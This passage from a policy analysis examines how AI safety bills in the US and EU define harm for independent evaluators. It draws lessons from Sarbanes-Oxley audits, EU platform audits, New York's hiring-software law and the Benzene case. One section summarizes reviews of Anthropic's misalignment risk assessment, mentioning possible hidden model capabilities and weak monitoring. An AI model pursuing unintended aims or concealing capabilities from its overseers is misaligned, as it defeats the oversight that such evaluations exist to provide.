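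### Asking whether a framework is adequate

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would address Wisor's problem by broadening the question the evaluator must answer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), a licensed IVO would both verify a large developer's compliance and assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and mitigation of risks were adequate. An IVO could report that a threshold of ten percentage points was too high, even if the developer had followed it.

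The committee's summary does not mention a benchmark for "adequate". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs and set their standards of practice. If those standards were general, each IVO would in effect decide how much harm a framework had to prevent, and developers would look for the IVO that required the least. The draft has some protection against this. The Center would review the results of every audit, so it could notice an IVO that had never found anything inadequate, and it could discipline IVOs that failed to meet the act's requirements. The FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced the following month, narrows the question to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

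Under the EU Code of Practice, the developer chooses which risks to assess beyond the four compulsory ones and decides which results are acceptable. Outside evaluators only test the model, so they need a precise description of what to test but not a definition of tolerable harm.

The Code exempts signatories from outside evaluation if their model is similar to one already considered safe, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. A developer could exploit these exceptions by interpreting "similar" broadly, or by demanding such specialized experience that nobody qualifies. A drafter who borrows the similarity exception should require a comparison with the last model that an outsider tested. Otherwise a developer could release six small updates, each similar to the one before, and end up with a far more capable model that no outsider had examined.

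### Judging the risk itself

Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 go further than any of these texts, because the evaluator would judge the level of risk. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) uses the four risks from Amodei's essay and calls them "enumerated risks". The developer would publish its own assessment of them at least every six months. An independent evaluator would then examine the models and safeguards and publish a review, which would cover:

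- whether the developer's report contains enough information
- how rigorous its analysis is
- whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate and how much they matter
- whether the evaluator disagrees with any key claim, especially the level of risk in each category.

The evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and ask the company questions. It would generally be free to publish what it liked, as long as it protected confidential information.

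The list identifies the areas to examine but doesn't specify how much risk is too much. Anthropic recommends defining "catastrophic" as California's SB 53 does, but that law gives no figure for probability. Under one of the framework's enforcement options, a government agency could fine a developer or stop it from releasing more models if a review found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". One suggested safeguard against overreach would prevent the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. With that safeguard, the evaluator would largely decide what "significant" meant, and a developer would have good reason to prefer an evaluator who rarely called a risk significant.

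Anthropic has an interest in the proposal because it would be one of the regulated companies. It already publishes risk reports and has outside experts review them, so complying would probably cost it less than a competitor starting from nothing. A short list of risks also limits what an evaluator must examine. Under the framework, Congress should leave state law alone unless it passes something at least as strong, but the bill that Anthropic later drafted would have displaced much state law. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not convinced that the bill would be better than no bill. Still, a company that only wanted light regulation would be unlikely to propose that outsiders publish criticism of it or that the government be able to block its models.

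### What METR was able to conclude

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. These reviews give some idea of what an evaluator could say under such a law.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) on a chain of claims, including that the models probably have no strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic gives its overall ratings in words, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low".

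Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed in October with the company's conclusion that the risk was low, but did not accept that the company had proved it. They agreed mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

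Jurkovic and colleagues had limited evidence. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Even so, that version included examples, missing from the public one, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

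Uncertainty remained even with greater access. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support a rating of "very low".

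If a law required the evaluator to decide only whether the risk was significant, the October review would count as a "no", and its criticism of the evidence would have no legal effect. Under Anthropic's proposal, the agency could also act if the evaluator had too little time or access, which might apply to a review based on a single document. But the proposal does not let the agency act on a finding that the developer has failed to show that the risk is low. A drafter could add that ground, with a mild consequence such as further testing before the next release.

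A drafter could also ask evaluators to give a probability range for words like "low". If one evaluator uses "low" to mean a 1 in 100 chance per year and another uses it to mean 1 in 10,000, they will appear to agree when they don't. The ranges would still be rough guesses, but they would let readers see the disagreement.

### Letting evaluators write the definition

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a bill introduced in December 2025, would have each evaluator propose its own definition of harm. An applicant for an IVO license names the risks it wants to verify. For each risk, it proposes a definition of "acceptable levels of mitigation", measurable outcomes that serve as a proxy for that level, a baseline, a target, data sources and a measurement method. The attorney general can license the applicant only for risks that its plan adequately covers, and must identify those risks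 in the license. *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), a summary by the legislature's research staff, says that nobody has to become an IVO or hire one.

This could produce precise definitions. An applicant might name the risk of chatbots encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, and propose to measure it with 20,000 simulated conversations. If chatbots currently gave harmful advice in 4 percent of those conversations, the target could be 0.5 percent. A legislature would struggle to write a definition this specific, and could not update it as easily. But evaluators will tend to apply to assess the risks that are easiest to measure, so Ohio might get several specialists in chatbot advice and none in loss of control. The bill also describes an IVO's work as preventing "personal injury and property damage", which seems to exclude discrimination and loss of privacy.

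The wording matters more than it would in most voluntary schemes because verification affects lawsuits. If someone sues over an injury that arose from a verified risk, the court presumes that the developer is not liable. To overcome that presumption, the injured person needs clear and convincing evidence that the developer did one of several listed things, such as misleading the IVO or ignoring its corrections, and that this caused the injury. Having a weak target is not one of them. Suppose a teenager is harmed after months of conversation with a verified chatbot, but the IVO's simulations lasted only ten minutes each. The presumption could still protect the developer, because the injury arose from the named risk even though the IVO never measured that form of it.

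Developers therefore have a reason to look for an IVO that gives its risk a broad name but sets an easy target. The IVO has a reason to choose a narrow name, because the attorney general must revoke its license if a model it verified causes a material harm of the type it set out to prevent, unless the public interest justifies a chance to fix the problem first. An IVO that verifies models for "self-harm" runs a greater risk of revocation than one that verifies them for "explicit instructions for self-harm in short conversations". The attorney general would have to watch for names that are too broad as well as too narrow.

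Under the provision on updates, an IVO can change its metrics as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who then has six months to reject the change. A developer whose model was about to fail could therefore press for a looser target and keep its verification during the review. If the attorney general rejects the change, the IVO has 30 days to revise its plan and consider whether to reassess the models it had verified.

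Ohio's bill solves one problem with narrow mandates by giving evaluators a place to record unexpected findings. An IVO's annual report must include anonymized descriptions of risks outside its license.

The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) follows the same plan, except that the applicant defines "acceptable levels of risk" instead of mitigation. The difference could matter when the number of attempts to misuse a model changes. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99 percent of requests for help with fraud. If criminals make 10,000 attempts, 100 succeed, and if they make a million, 10,000 succeed. The level of mitigation is the same in both cases, but the risk is a hundred times higher in the second. Minnesota's wording is better on this point, though its metrics have to show whether the chosen level of risk "produces beneficial outcomes", which is harder to measure than anything Ohio requires.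 The bill also includes a presumption against liability but does not list the ways to rebut it, so courts would have to work them out.

Virginia decided to study the idea first. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) required a legislative commission to consider, among other things, whether "identifiable and measurable metrics" for levels of AI risk are available, and to report by November 1, 2026. CCIA said Illinois should have followed this example. Ohio's scheme depends on such metrics, so studying them first makes sense, but in the meantime nobody defines harm and evaluators have no legal mandate.

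### How California dropped its definition

The version of SB 813 before California's legislature in June 2026 would have left the definition to a new seven-member public commission. The commission would have written minimum compliance standards, based on state law, and "advanced safety standards" for developers that wanted to show they had done substantially more. Under the advanced standards, an independent verification organization would have judged whether a model's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, its foreseeable uses and misuses, the people affected, and the severity and likelihood of harm.

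"Appropriate" is vague on its own, but the commission would have had to define it before any IVO applied it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments requiring "objective and clearly defined criteria". The Alliance for Secure AI supported this approach because technical requirements written into a statute can become obsolete before they take effect.

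The California Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI. It also said the bill did not make clear whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rulemaking procedure, which includes public comment and judicial review. TechNet expected California's definition of exceeding compliance to conflict with other states' definitions.

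The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has no commission, advanced standards or test of appropriate risk. The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs that have shown expertise in "assessing the risks posed by an AI system or model" and in choosing metrics and methods for doing so. The law doesn't specify which risks, how severe they must be or what result would count as a failure. Applicants describe their benchmarks and methods, and later summarize them in annual reports to the agency and the legislature. They don't have to propose an acceptable level of risk, although applicants in Ohio would.

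Each IVO therefore decides what counts as harm, while the agency judges whether the IVO is competent and independent. This vagueness is less dangerous than it would be in a law with penalties, because an IVO's conclusion does not block or permit anything. The main risk is misleading customers. A developer whose model is easy to manipulate could choose an IVO that tests only cybersecurity, then advertise a good result from a state-designated evaluator. The agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any model, but most customers will never see that statement. The agency's procedures for suspending an IVO must account for failures to follow "appropriate standards", but the law doesn't identify those standards.

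The companion law, AB 1405, creates the register that AI auditors must join from 2029. The business groups that opposed AB 1405 described AI auditing as "virtually non-existent" and wanted auditors to have certification, clear standards and legal accountability for misconduct. A register makes it easier to identify and discipline auditors but does not define the harm they should look for.

Governor Newsom followed the two laws on September 18 with Executive Order N-9-26, which includes the request for advice on loss-of-control incidents. SB 813 gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria, so the earlier deadline of May 1, 2027 that Mondaq reports probably comes from the order. Although the agency could not require developers to hire an IVO, it could use the criteria to restore some of what the bill lost, for example by requiring every IVO to be able to assess a short list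 of risks.

### Making evaluator shopping harder

Loose definitions give developers a reason to shop for an evaluator, because honest evaluators can reach different answers. Suppose three evaluators set the threshold for dangerous biological uplift at 5, 10 and 15 percentage points, respectively. The model in the opening example, at eight points, fails with the first and passes with the other two, so a developer that can choose its evaluator can pass by picking either of those two.

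Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random in important cases. Rating the reasoning is sensible because an agency can do it without knowing the true level of risk. Random assignment would stop the developer from choosing its evaluator, but with the same three evaluators the model would still have a two in three chance of passing. Anthropic also proposes paying evaluators from a common industry fund, which would weaken their incentive to please a particular client but would not make them use the same definitions.

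Using one evaluator for several companies avoids this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same month. Readers can compare the four companies without wondering whether different evaluators meant different things by risk. But participation was voluntary, and relying on one evaluator would extend any blind spot it had to the whole industry.

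A law could instead let evaluators keep their own thresholds but require them to report results against a common threshold set by a public agency as well. If the agency chose eight points for biological uplift, all three evaluators would have to report that the model had reached that threshold, and the two that still considered the model safe would have to explain why. The law could also require developers to disclose every evaluator they had approached in the previous year and any engagement they had ended early. A developer that had spoken to five evaluators and hired the one with the highest threshold would have to defend that choice in public.

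## What happened when auditors were given vague or narrow terms

The first compulsory audits of AI developers, in Illinois, will not begin until 2028, so nobody knows yet how auditors will interpret the definitions in AI law. But auditors in other fields have worked under disputed definitions. American audits of company controls cost far more than expected, and auditors of large online platforms in Europe avoided judging the hardest risks. In New York City, most of the employers that researchers checked had published no audit.

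### Looking for a "material weakness"

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 requires managers to report each year on whether their company's internal controls work. These controls are the routines that keep the accounts accurate, such as a second signature on large payments. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. A single "material weakness" means the controls fail. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the act created to supervise auditors under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), defines that term.

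The PCAOB first defined "material weakness" in Auditing Standard 2, which the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Auditing Standard No. 2* (2004) reproduces. Controls had a material weakness if there was "more than a remote likelihood" that they would fail to prevent or detect a material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to matter to investors. A "significant deficiency" was a lesser finding with the same likelihood test, but it covered any misstatement that was "more than inconsequential".

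The PCAOB chose these words to make the test less vague. The older professional standard tested whether controls reduced the risk to "a relatively low level" and left lesser faults almost entirely to the auditor's judgment. The PCAOB wanted auditors to reach more consistent results and be accountable for them, so it borrowed the word "remote" from an accounting rule on uncertain losses. That rule sorts future events into probable, reasonably possible and remote, where remote means that the chance of the event is slight.

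Before the standard took effect, most people who commented on the definitions said the threshold was too low, and some proposed "reasonably possible" instead. The PCAOB kept its wording and replied that auditors should also consider whether other controls would catch the same error.

Suppose a company's auditor treats $5 million as material, and one clerk can approve invoices of up to $20,000 alone. The clerk would have to approve 250 false invoices unnoticed before the accounts were materially wrong. That is unlikely, but an auditor would struggle to show that the chance was slight, so the safest course is to test the control. The law firm Cooley quotes commentators who feared that the definitions would make auditors worry about "hypothetical situations that have not occurred and are not very likely to occur."

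Fear of blame probably also pushed auditors to test more, though the evidence is circumstantial. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed in 2002. Auditors could bill clients for unnecessary tests, but if they skipped a test and missed a weakness, investors could sue them or the PCAOB could discipline them. The wording made skipping a test riskier, because after an error has happened it is hard to argue that its chance was only slight.

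The standard also created work unrelated to the definition. Auditors had to trace transactions themselves from their origin to the published accounts, and they had to rely mainly on evidence from their own tests, even if the company had competent internal auditors.

### What the audits cost and what they found

By 2007, published estimates of the annual cost ranged from $860,000 to $5.4 million per company, according to the SEC (2009). The same study cites the accounting professors William Kinney and Marcy Shepardson, who found that audit fees rose by an average of 114 percent when companies first had their controls audited in 2004.

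In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of a Revised Auditing Standard on Internal Control*, a board member reported that the share of companies disclosing a material weakness fell from 16.9 percent in the first year to 10.5 percent in the second and 5.4 percent in the third. The board member took this as a sign that companies were finding and fixing their problems, and argued that the benefits outweighed the costs "by any measure".

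Company executives were less enthusiastic. In the SEC's survey, 73 percent said that complying with Section 404 had improved their internal controls, and 48 percent said it had made them better at preventing and detecting fraud. But most who answered an optional question on costs and benefits thought the costs were greater.

### The new definition of 2007

The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) replaced the earlier standard and changed several things at once.

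| Subject | Auditing Standard 2 | Auditing Standard 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood needed for a material weakness | "More than a remote likelihood" | "A reasonable possibility" |
| Significant deficiency | More than a remote likelihood of a "more than inconsequential" misstatement | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit attention |
| Choosing what to test | Controls for all significant accounts | Starts from the overall risks and works down to the accounts most likely to be materially wrong |
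| Using the company's own tests | Limited, because the auditor had to gather the main evidence | Wider, depending on the testers' competence and objectivity and on the risk |

The likelihood test changed less than it seems. Under the new standard, a "reasonable possibility" includes anything "reasonably possible" or "probable" under the accounting rule on uncertain losses. Together, those two categories cover every event that is more than remote, as a note in the old standard had already explained. According to Compliance Week, the PCAOB still considered its approach to likelihood and size "fundamentally sound" when it proposed the change.

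The two phrases could still affect auditors differently. A cautious auditor who reads "more than remote" starts by imagining an event barely likely enough to count, while "reasonable possibility" suggests an ordinary case well above that minimum.

Under the new standard, auditors also did not need to test a control if its failure would create no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement. The auditor in the invoice example could cite this rule to justify not testing the clerk's control, if a monthly budget review would expose the false invoices long before they reached $5 million. The auditor could have made a similar argument under the old standard, but it did not permit skipping the test as plainly.

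### Did the new definition reduce the cost?

The SEC surveyed company executives in December 2008 and January 2009 and received 3,138 responses. It compared financial years ending before and after November 15, 2007, when the new standard became compulsory.

| Average per company | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, companies with an outside audit of controls | $2.87 million | $2.33 million | Down 19% |
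| Fees for that audit | $821,000 | $652,000 | Down 21% |
| Total cost, smaller companies in their first year of outside audit | $755,000 | $760,000 | No significant change |
| Fees for that audit, same smaller companies | $228,000 | $161,000 | Down 30% |
| Total cost, companies with no outside audit of controls | $425,000 | $336,000 | No significant change |

The fall of 19 percent is not good evidence that the reforms worked. The SEC warned that the second group might include more small companies, whose costs are lower, and that companies get better at complying as they gain experience. Costs had also been falling since the first year, before anyone changed the standard.

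Companies in their first year of audit give a fairer comparison, because none of them had practice. Among the smaller ones, auditors' fees fell but total costs did not. The companies' spending on their own staff rose by about $58,000, nearly as much as the fees fell. That rise was not statistically significant, but it would fit a shift of work from the auditor to the company. Results for more experienced companies of the same size are inconsistent. Total costs halved for those in their second year (about 40 companies before and 40 after) but barely changed for those with three or more years of experience.

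Kinney and Shepardson provide the best evidence that the 2007 reforms had some effect. The increase in audit fees for first-time companies was 114 percent in 2004, 100 percent in 2005, 91 percent in 2006 and 54 percent in 2007. It fell by 37 percentage points in 2007, compared with 9 the year before.

None of these figures isolates the effect of the new definition of a material weakness. Data from the transition period might have done so, because CFO reported that auditors would have to use the definition then, before the rest of the standard became compulsory. But the SEC's survey does not separate those months. The effects of the new auditing standard are also hard to separate from those of the guidance that the SEC gave managers in June 2007.

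The formal threshold did not change, so the likelier causes are the instructions on what to skip and whose tests to trust. A later SEC study, summarized by Cooley, also credited the 2007 reforms with reducing the burden on companies worth roughly $75 million to $250 million, but it too assessed the reforms together.

The lighter audits do not seem to have lost much value. SEC staff interviewed 30 lenders, analysts and other people who rely on company accounts, and most said that the benefits had not changed substantially over time. The sample was small, and those people could not see weaknesses that auditors had missed.

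A drafter could have recognized this problem before the first audit, because the companies that would pay for the audits had already said the threshold was too low. Since companies complain about most regulation, drafters would learn more by asking several prospective evaluators which tests they would leave out under the proposed wording. If none can name one, the definition has no practical lower limit. Phrases that describe a risk by what it is not are especially suspect. The Illinois bill that covered any "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" from AI has the same form as "more than remote", and an evaluator worried about liability would probably treat it the same way.

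### Auditing "systemic risk" on online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much looser term. Its systemic risks are those of large online services, and the phrase has a separate meaning in the AI Act. Article 34 tells very large platforms and search engines to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" any systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services, according to the text in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. They must do so at least once a year. Hacker and colleagues describe four categories:

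- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights
- harm to civic discourse and elections
- harm to minors and to people's well-being.

The act does not say how much harm makes a risk systemic, or what a diligent assessment involves. Article 37, which appears in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires each service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service complies with all the duties in the act's third chapter and with any codes of conduct it has joined. For each duty, the auditor gives one of three opinions (positive, positive with comments, or negative) or explains why it could not reach one.

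Some of these duties are easy to audit. A platform has to keep a public archive of its advertisements, for example, so an auditor can place a few test advertisements and see whether they appear there. Article 34 is much harder to audit, because the auditor has to decide whether the platform searched carefully enough for harms that nobody has defined.

Nineteen companies published the first round of audit reports at the end of 2024. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), a review of most of these reports, found that auditors seemed reluctant to interpret the law or assess systemic risks in a meaningful way. They seemed especially reluctant with recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees. The review also criticized what it considered illegitimate gaps in the audits. Some reports disclosed that the platforms themselves had supplied the benchmarks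 for compliance.

Suppose a video platform defines a diligent assessment as one in which a risk committee meets four times a year and reviews every entry in its register. An auditor can confirm the meetings from the minutes and give a positive opinion, even if nobody has examined whether the platform's recommendations lead depressed teenagers to videos about self-harm. The opinion is accurate, but most readers would take it to mean much more than it does.

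Better methods exist, but they take a lot of work. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) considers how auditors could sample content and assess whether it is legal. Suppose 1 post in 10,000 is illegal. A random sample of 10,000 posts would contain one illegal post on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. To estimate the rate to within about 20 percent, an auditor would need roughly 100 illegal posts, which would require a sample of about a million. At one minute per post, the legal review would take nearly 17,000 hours. Reviewing only the posts that users had reported would take much less time, but it would miss whatever users did not report.

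Illegal content is the easiest of the four categories to measure, because a court can decide whether a post breaks the law. By contrast, auditors could not determine from any sample of posts how much a platform had harmed civic discourse.

### Later audits and the Commission's response

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers the second, larger round of audits and compares reports on 21 platforms and two search engines. Comparing audit reports, like comparing AI evaluations, means little if the benchmarks differ.

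The European Commission has rules on how auditors should conduct these independent audits, which it describes as an important tool for supervising the platforms. It has also begun to clarify what systemic risk means. In 2024 it published guidelines on reducing risks to elections, and it later produced a report with the national regulators on the systemic risks that recur across platforms. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* says that the report nevertheless describes the platforms' management of those risks as generally effective. The report draws on both independent research and the platforms' own data, so this conclusion may share some of the audits' weaknesses.

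A catalog of common risks should make it harder for a platform to omit an obvious one from its assessment. It is less help in deciding whether the platform has done enough about a risk, a judgment that auditors avoided in the first round.

The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act suggests that regulators also find specific duties easier to enforce. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million over misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. None of those findings required the Commission to decide what counts as a systemic risk.

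### Why one group did more and the other did less

Uncertainty about a definition seems to have led company auditors to test more and platform auditors to make fewer judgments, most likely because they feared different mistakes. A company auditor who missed a weakness could be sued if the accounts turned out to be wrong, and more testing was a good defense. Company auditors could also measure the harm in dollars and draw on decades of professional standards.

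A platform auditor had no such unit and very little precedent. An auditor who reported that a platform was managing its election risks badly would have to defend their interpretation of the law to the client paying for the audit, and the Commission or a court might later reject that interpretation. An auditor who applied the client's benchmark only had to defend how they had checked the platform against it.

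The same vague phrase could therefore have opposite effects in two AI laws. An evaluator that could lose its license under the FRONTIER Act would tend to test too much, as the company auditors did. One working under California's SB 813, which has no similar penalty, would be more likely to test only what is easy to check. To predict how a definition will affect testing, a drafter also has to look at who pays the evaluator and what happens if the evaluator is wrong.

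A draft law has a problem if, like the Digital Services Act, it requires an audit opinion on a duty without saying who sets the passing level, because the company under audit will then usually set it. The simplest fix is for the regulator to set a common benchmark, like the threshold suggested earlier for AI evaluators. If it is too early for that, the law could require auditors to state publicly whose benchmark they used and whether they would have chosen a stricter one. This would make it harder for an auditor to pass the video platform based on four committee meetings.

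### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 went wrong in a different way, because many employers could decide it did not apply to them. The city council passed it in 2021 to address bias in software that screens job applicants, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' responses to the law, no other jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses a covered tool must commission an independent audit for race and gender bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

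The auditor's task is unusually well defined. For each group, the auditor divides the share of applicants the tool selects by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 38 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.76. Employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The law does not require an audit for bias by age or disability, so a tool that rejected most applicants over 50 could still receive a clean report.

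The problem is the definition of a covered tool, which must "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. The city's rules define this phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people.

If an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40 percent, an interview 45 percent and references 15 percent, the tool is not covered and the employer needs no audit. If the employer swaps the weights of the software and the interview, the tool is covered. The software could be equally biased in both cases, and in the first it could still keep many people from getting the job. Nobody outside the company can tell which weights it uses, and many recruiters who look at a score alongside a résumé could not state the weights they use.

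### What 155 students found

*Null Compliance* was a collaboration between Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports. Its 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6 percent) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3 percent). Consumer Reports concluded in *New Research* that the law was falling far short of its goals and that job seekers could not be expected to find or use the documents.

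These percentages don't measure compliance rates, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. If 20 did, 18 published audits would mean 90 percent complied, but if 200 did, the rate would be only 9 percent. The students may also have missed reports that employers posted in obscure places, and they did their work only months after enforcement began.

When an employer publishes nothing, the public cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no software, or has decided that its software is not covered. The study's title refers to this uncertainty.

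Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring software may be mostly fair, but *Null Compliance* suggests that employers' discretion could also explain these results. An employer whose tool scored 0.76 would have had a strong reason to conclude that the tool only supported its recruiters' decisions and needed no published audit. If enough employers did this, the published results would make hiring software look fairer than it is. A narrow definition can distort the evidence about a risk as well as reduce the number of audits.

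### What the state comptroller found

New York State's comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed how New York City enforced its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NYC State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's December 2025 report called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) mentions problems with the handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* reports that city officials examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found 17 at the same companies.

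This comparison shows that the definition was not the only problem and that better enforcement would have helped even without an amendment. Both reviews covered the same companies under the same law, but the more careful reviewer found violations that the city had missed. DCI Consulting reports that the city has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

But better enforcement has limits. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or publish an audit. The city could not rely on complaints to find these violations, because applicants often do not know that software has screened them. To prove a violation, the city would have to learn how a company weighs each factor in its hiring decisions, and it would have little reason to investigate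 that company.

A drafter can check for this weakness by asking what the regulator would notice if a company covered by the law did nothing. In New York, the regulator would notice nothing unusual. One remedy is to define coverage by facts that an outsider can check, such as whether an employer has bought software that ranks applicants. But this would also cover employers that hardly use the software, and each of them would have to pay for an audit.

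A cheaper remedy is to require any employer that scores applicants with software and claims to be exempt to file a one-page statement each year, naming the tool and explaining why the law does not cover it. The city could then count the exemptions, compare them with the software companies' customer lists and investigate the least convincing claims.

AI laws could use the same device, because a false statement would be much easier to punish than silence. A developer that stopped training just below 10^26 operations would state the figure and how it was calculated. A signatory to the EU Code of Practice that used the exception for similar models would name the older model and list the differences.

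## Legal limits on open-ended terms

Loose wording can also make a law unenforceable. American courts have narrowed or blocked several laws because of open-ended terms for risk or harm, and in 2022 the British government removed one such term from a bill before Parliament passed it. No court has yet ruled on the definition of harm in a frontier AI law, so predictions about how courts would treat those laws rely on cases about other subjects.

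### How much risk the Benzene case required

In 1970 Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set workplace standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe or healthful employment. For toxic substances, OSHA had to choose the standard that best ensured, as far as feasible, that no worker would suffer material harm to their health. Congress did not specify in either instruction how much risk was too much.

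Benzene, a chemical found in gasoline, can cause leukemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It reasoned that nobody had shown any dose of a carcinogen to be safe, so the limit should be the lowest that industry could achieve. A federal appeals court threw out the new limit, holding that the statute did not give OSHA "unbridled discretion" to pursue risk-free workplaces regardless of cost (passage reproduced on FindLaw).

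In *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected OSHA's limit on benzene exposure, but no single line of reasoning had a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion. He reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that "a significant risk of material health impairment exists" before setting a standard, according to a summary by the Washington Legal Foundation (2020), a group that favors limited regulation. The plurality inferred this requirement from the word "safe", partly because the statute might otherwise have given OSHA more power than Congress may delegate.

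Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. If regularly breathing gasoline vapor that is 2 percent benzene carries a one in a thousand chance of death, however, a reasonable person might well call the risk significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and the plurality left the cases in between to OSHA. It also said that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA could rely on reputable scientific opinion and make assumptions that risked too much protection rather than too little.

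The Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* summarizes the other opinions. Justice William Rehnquist would have declared the provision unconstitutional because it gave OSHA no real guidance. Justice Lewis Powell thought OSHA also had to show that the costs were reasonably related to the benefits. In his concurrence, which appears in Cetient's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Powell inferred from OSHA's willingness to impose costs of hundreds of millions of dollars that it considered the risk significant, but he found too little evidence that it was. Four justices dissented.

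OSHA then did the calculation and, in 1987, issued the same limit of 1 part per million. It estimated that 45 years of work at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at the new one. The ruling delayed the limit by nine years, but it also gave OSHA a working benchmark. The agency has since treated a risk of one death per 1,000 workers over a working life as clearly significant.

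The requirement is harder to meet where there is little data. A Justice Department brief gives the example of cottonseed mills, where medical experts agreed that the dust had biological effects like those of dust in cotton textile mills. In 1985, however, OSHA found too little evidence of a significant risk that a lower exposure limit would reduce. The experts had unanimously recommended medical checks for the workers, partly to gather the evidence for a proper assessment. OSHA required the checks, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision.

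The Benzene case interprets one federal statute, so it does not govern California's SB 53 or Illinois's SB 315, but courts might well treat a federal AI law similarly. If Congress told the Department of Commerce to prevent "public harm" from AI, and the department suspended a model only because nobody had proved it safe, a court would probably ask for a finding that the danger was significant. The cottonseed decision suggests that courts would uphold a duty to test on weaker evidence of danger, because testing is how an agency finds out whether a risk is significant. A drafter can therefore use looser wording for what the evaluator examines than for an order that stops a release.

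### When a law is too vague to enforce

A law violates the US Constitution's guarantee of due process if it is so vague that people of ordinary intelligence cannot tell what it prohibits, or that it invites arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, stated this test in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

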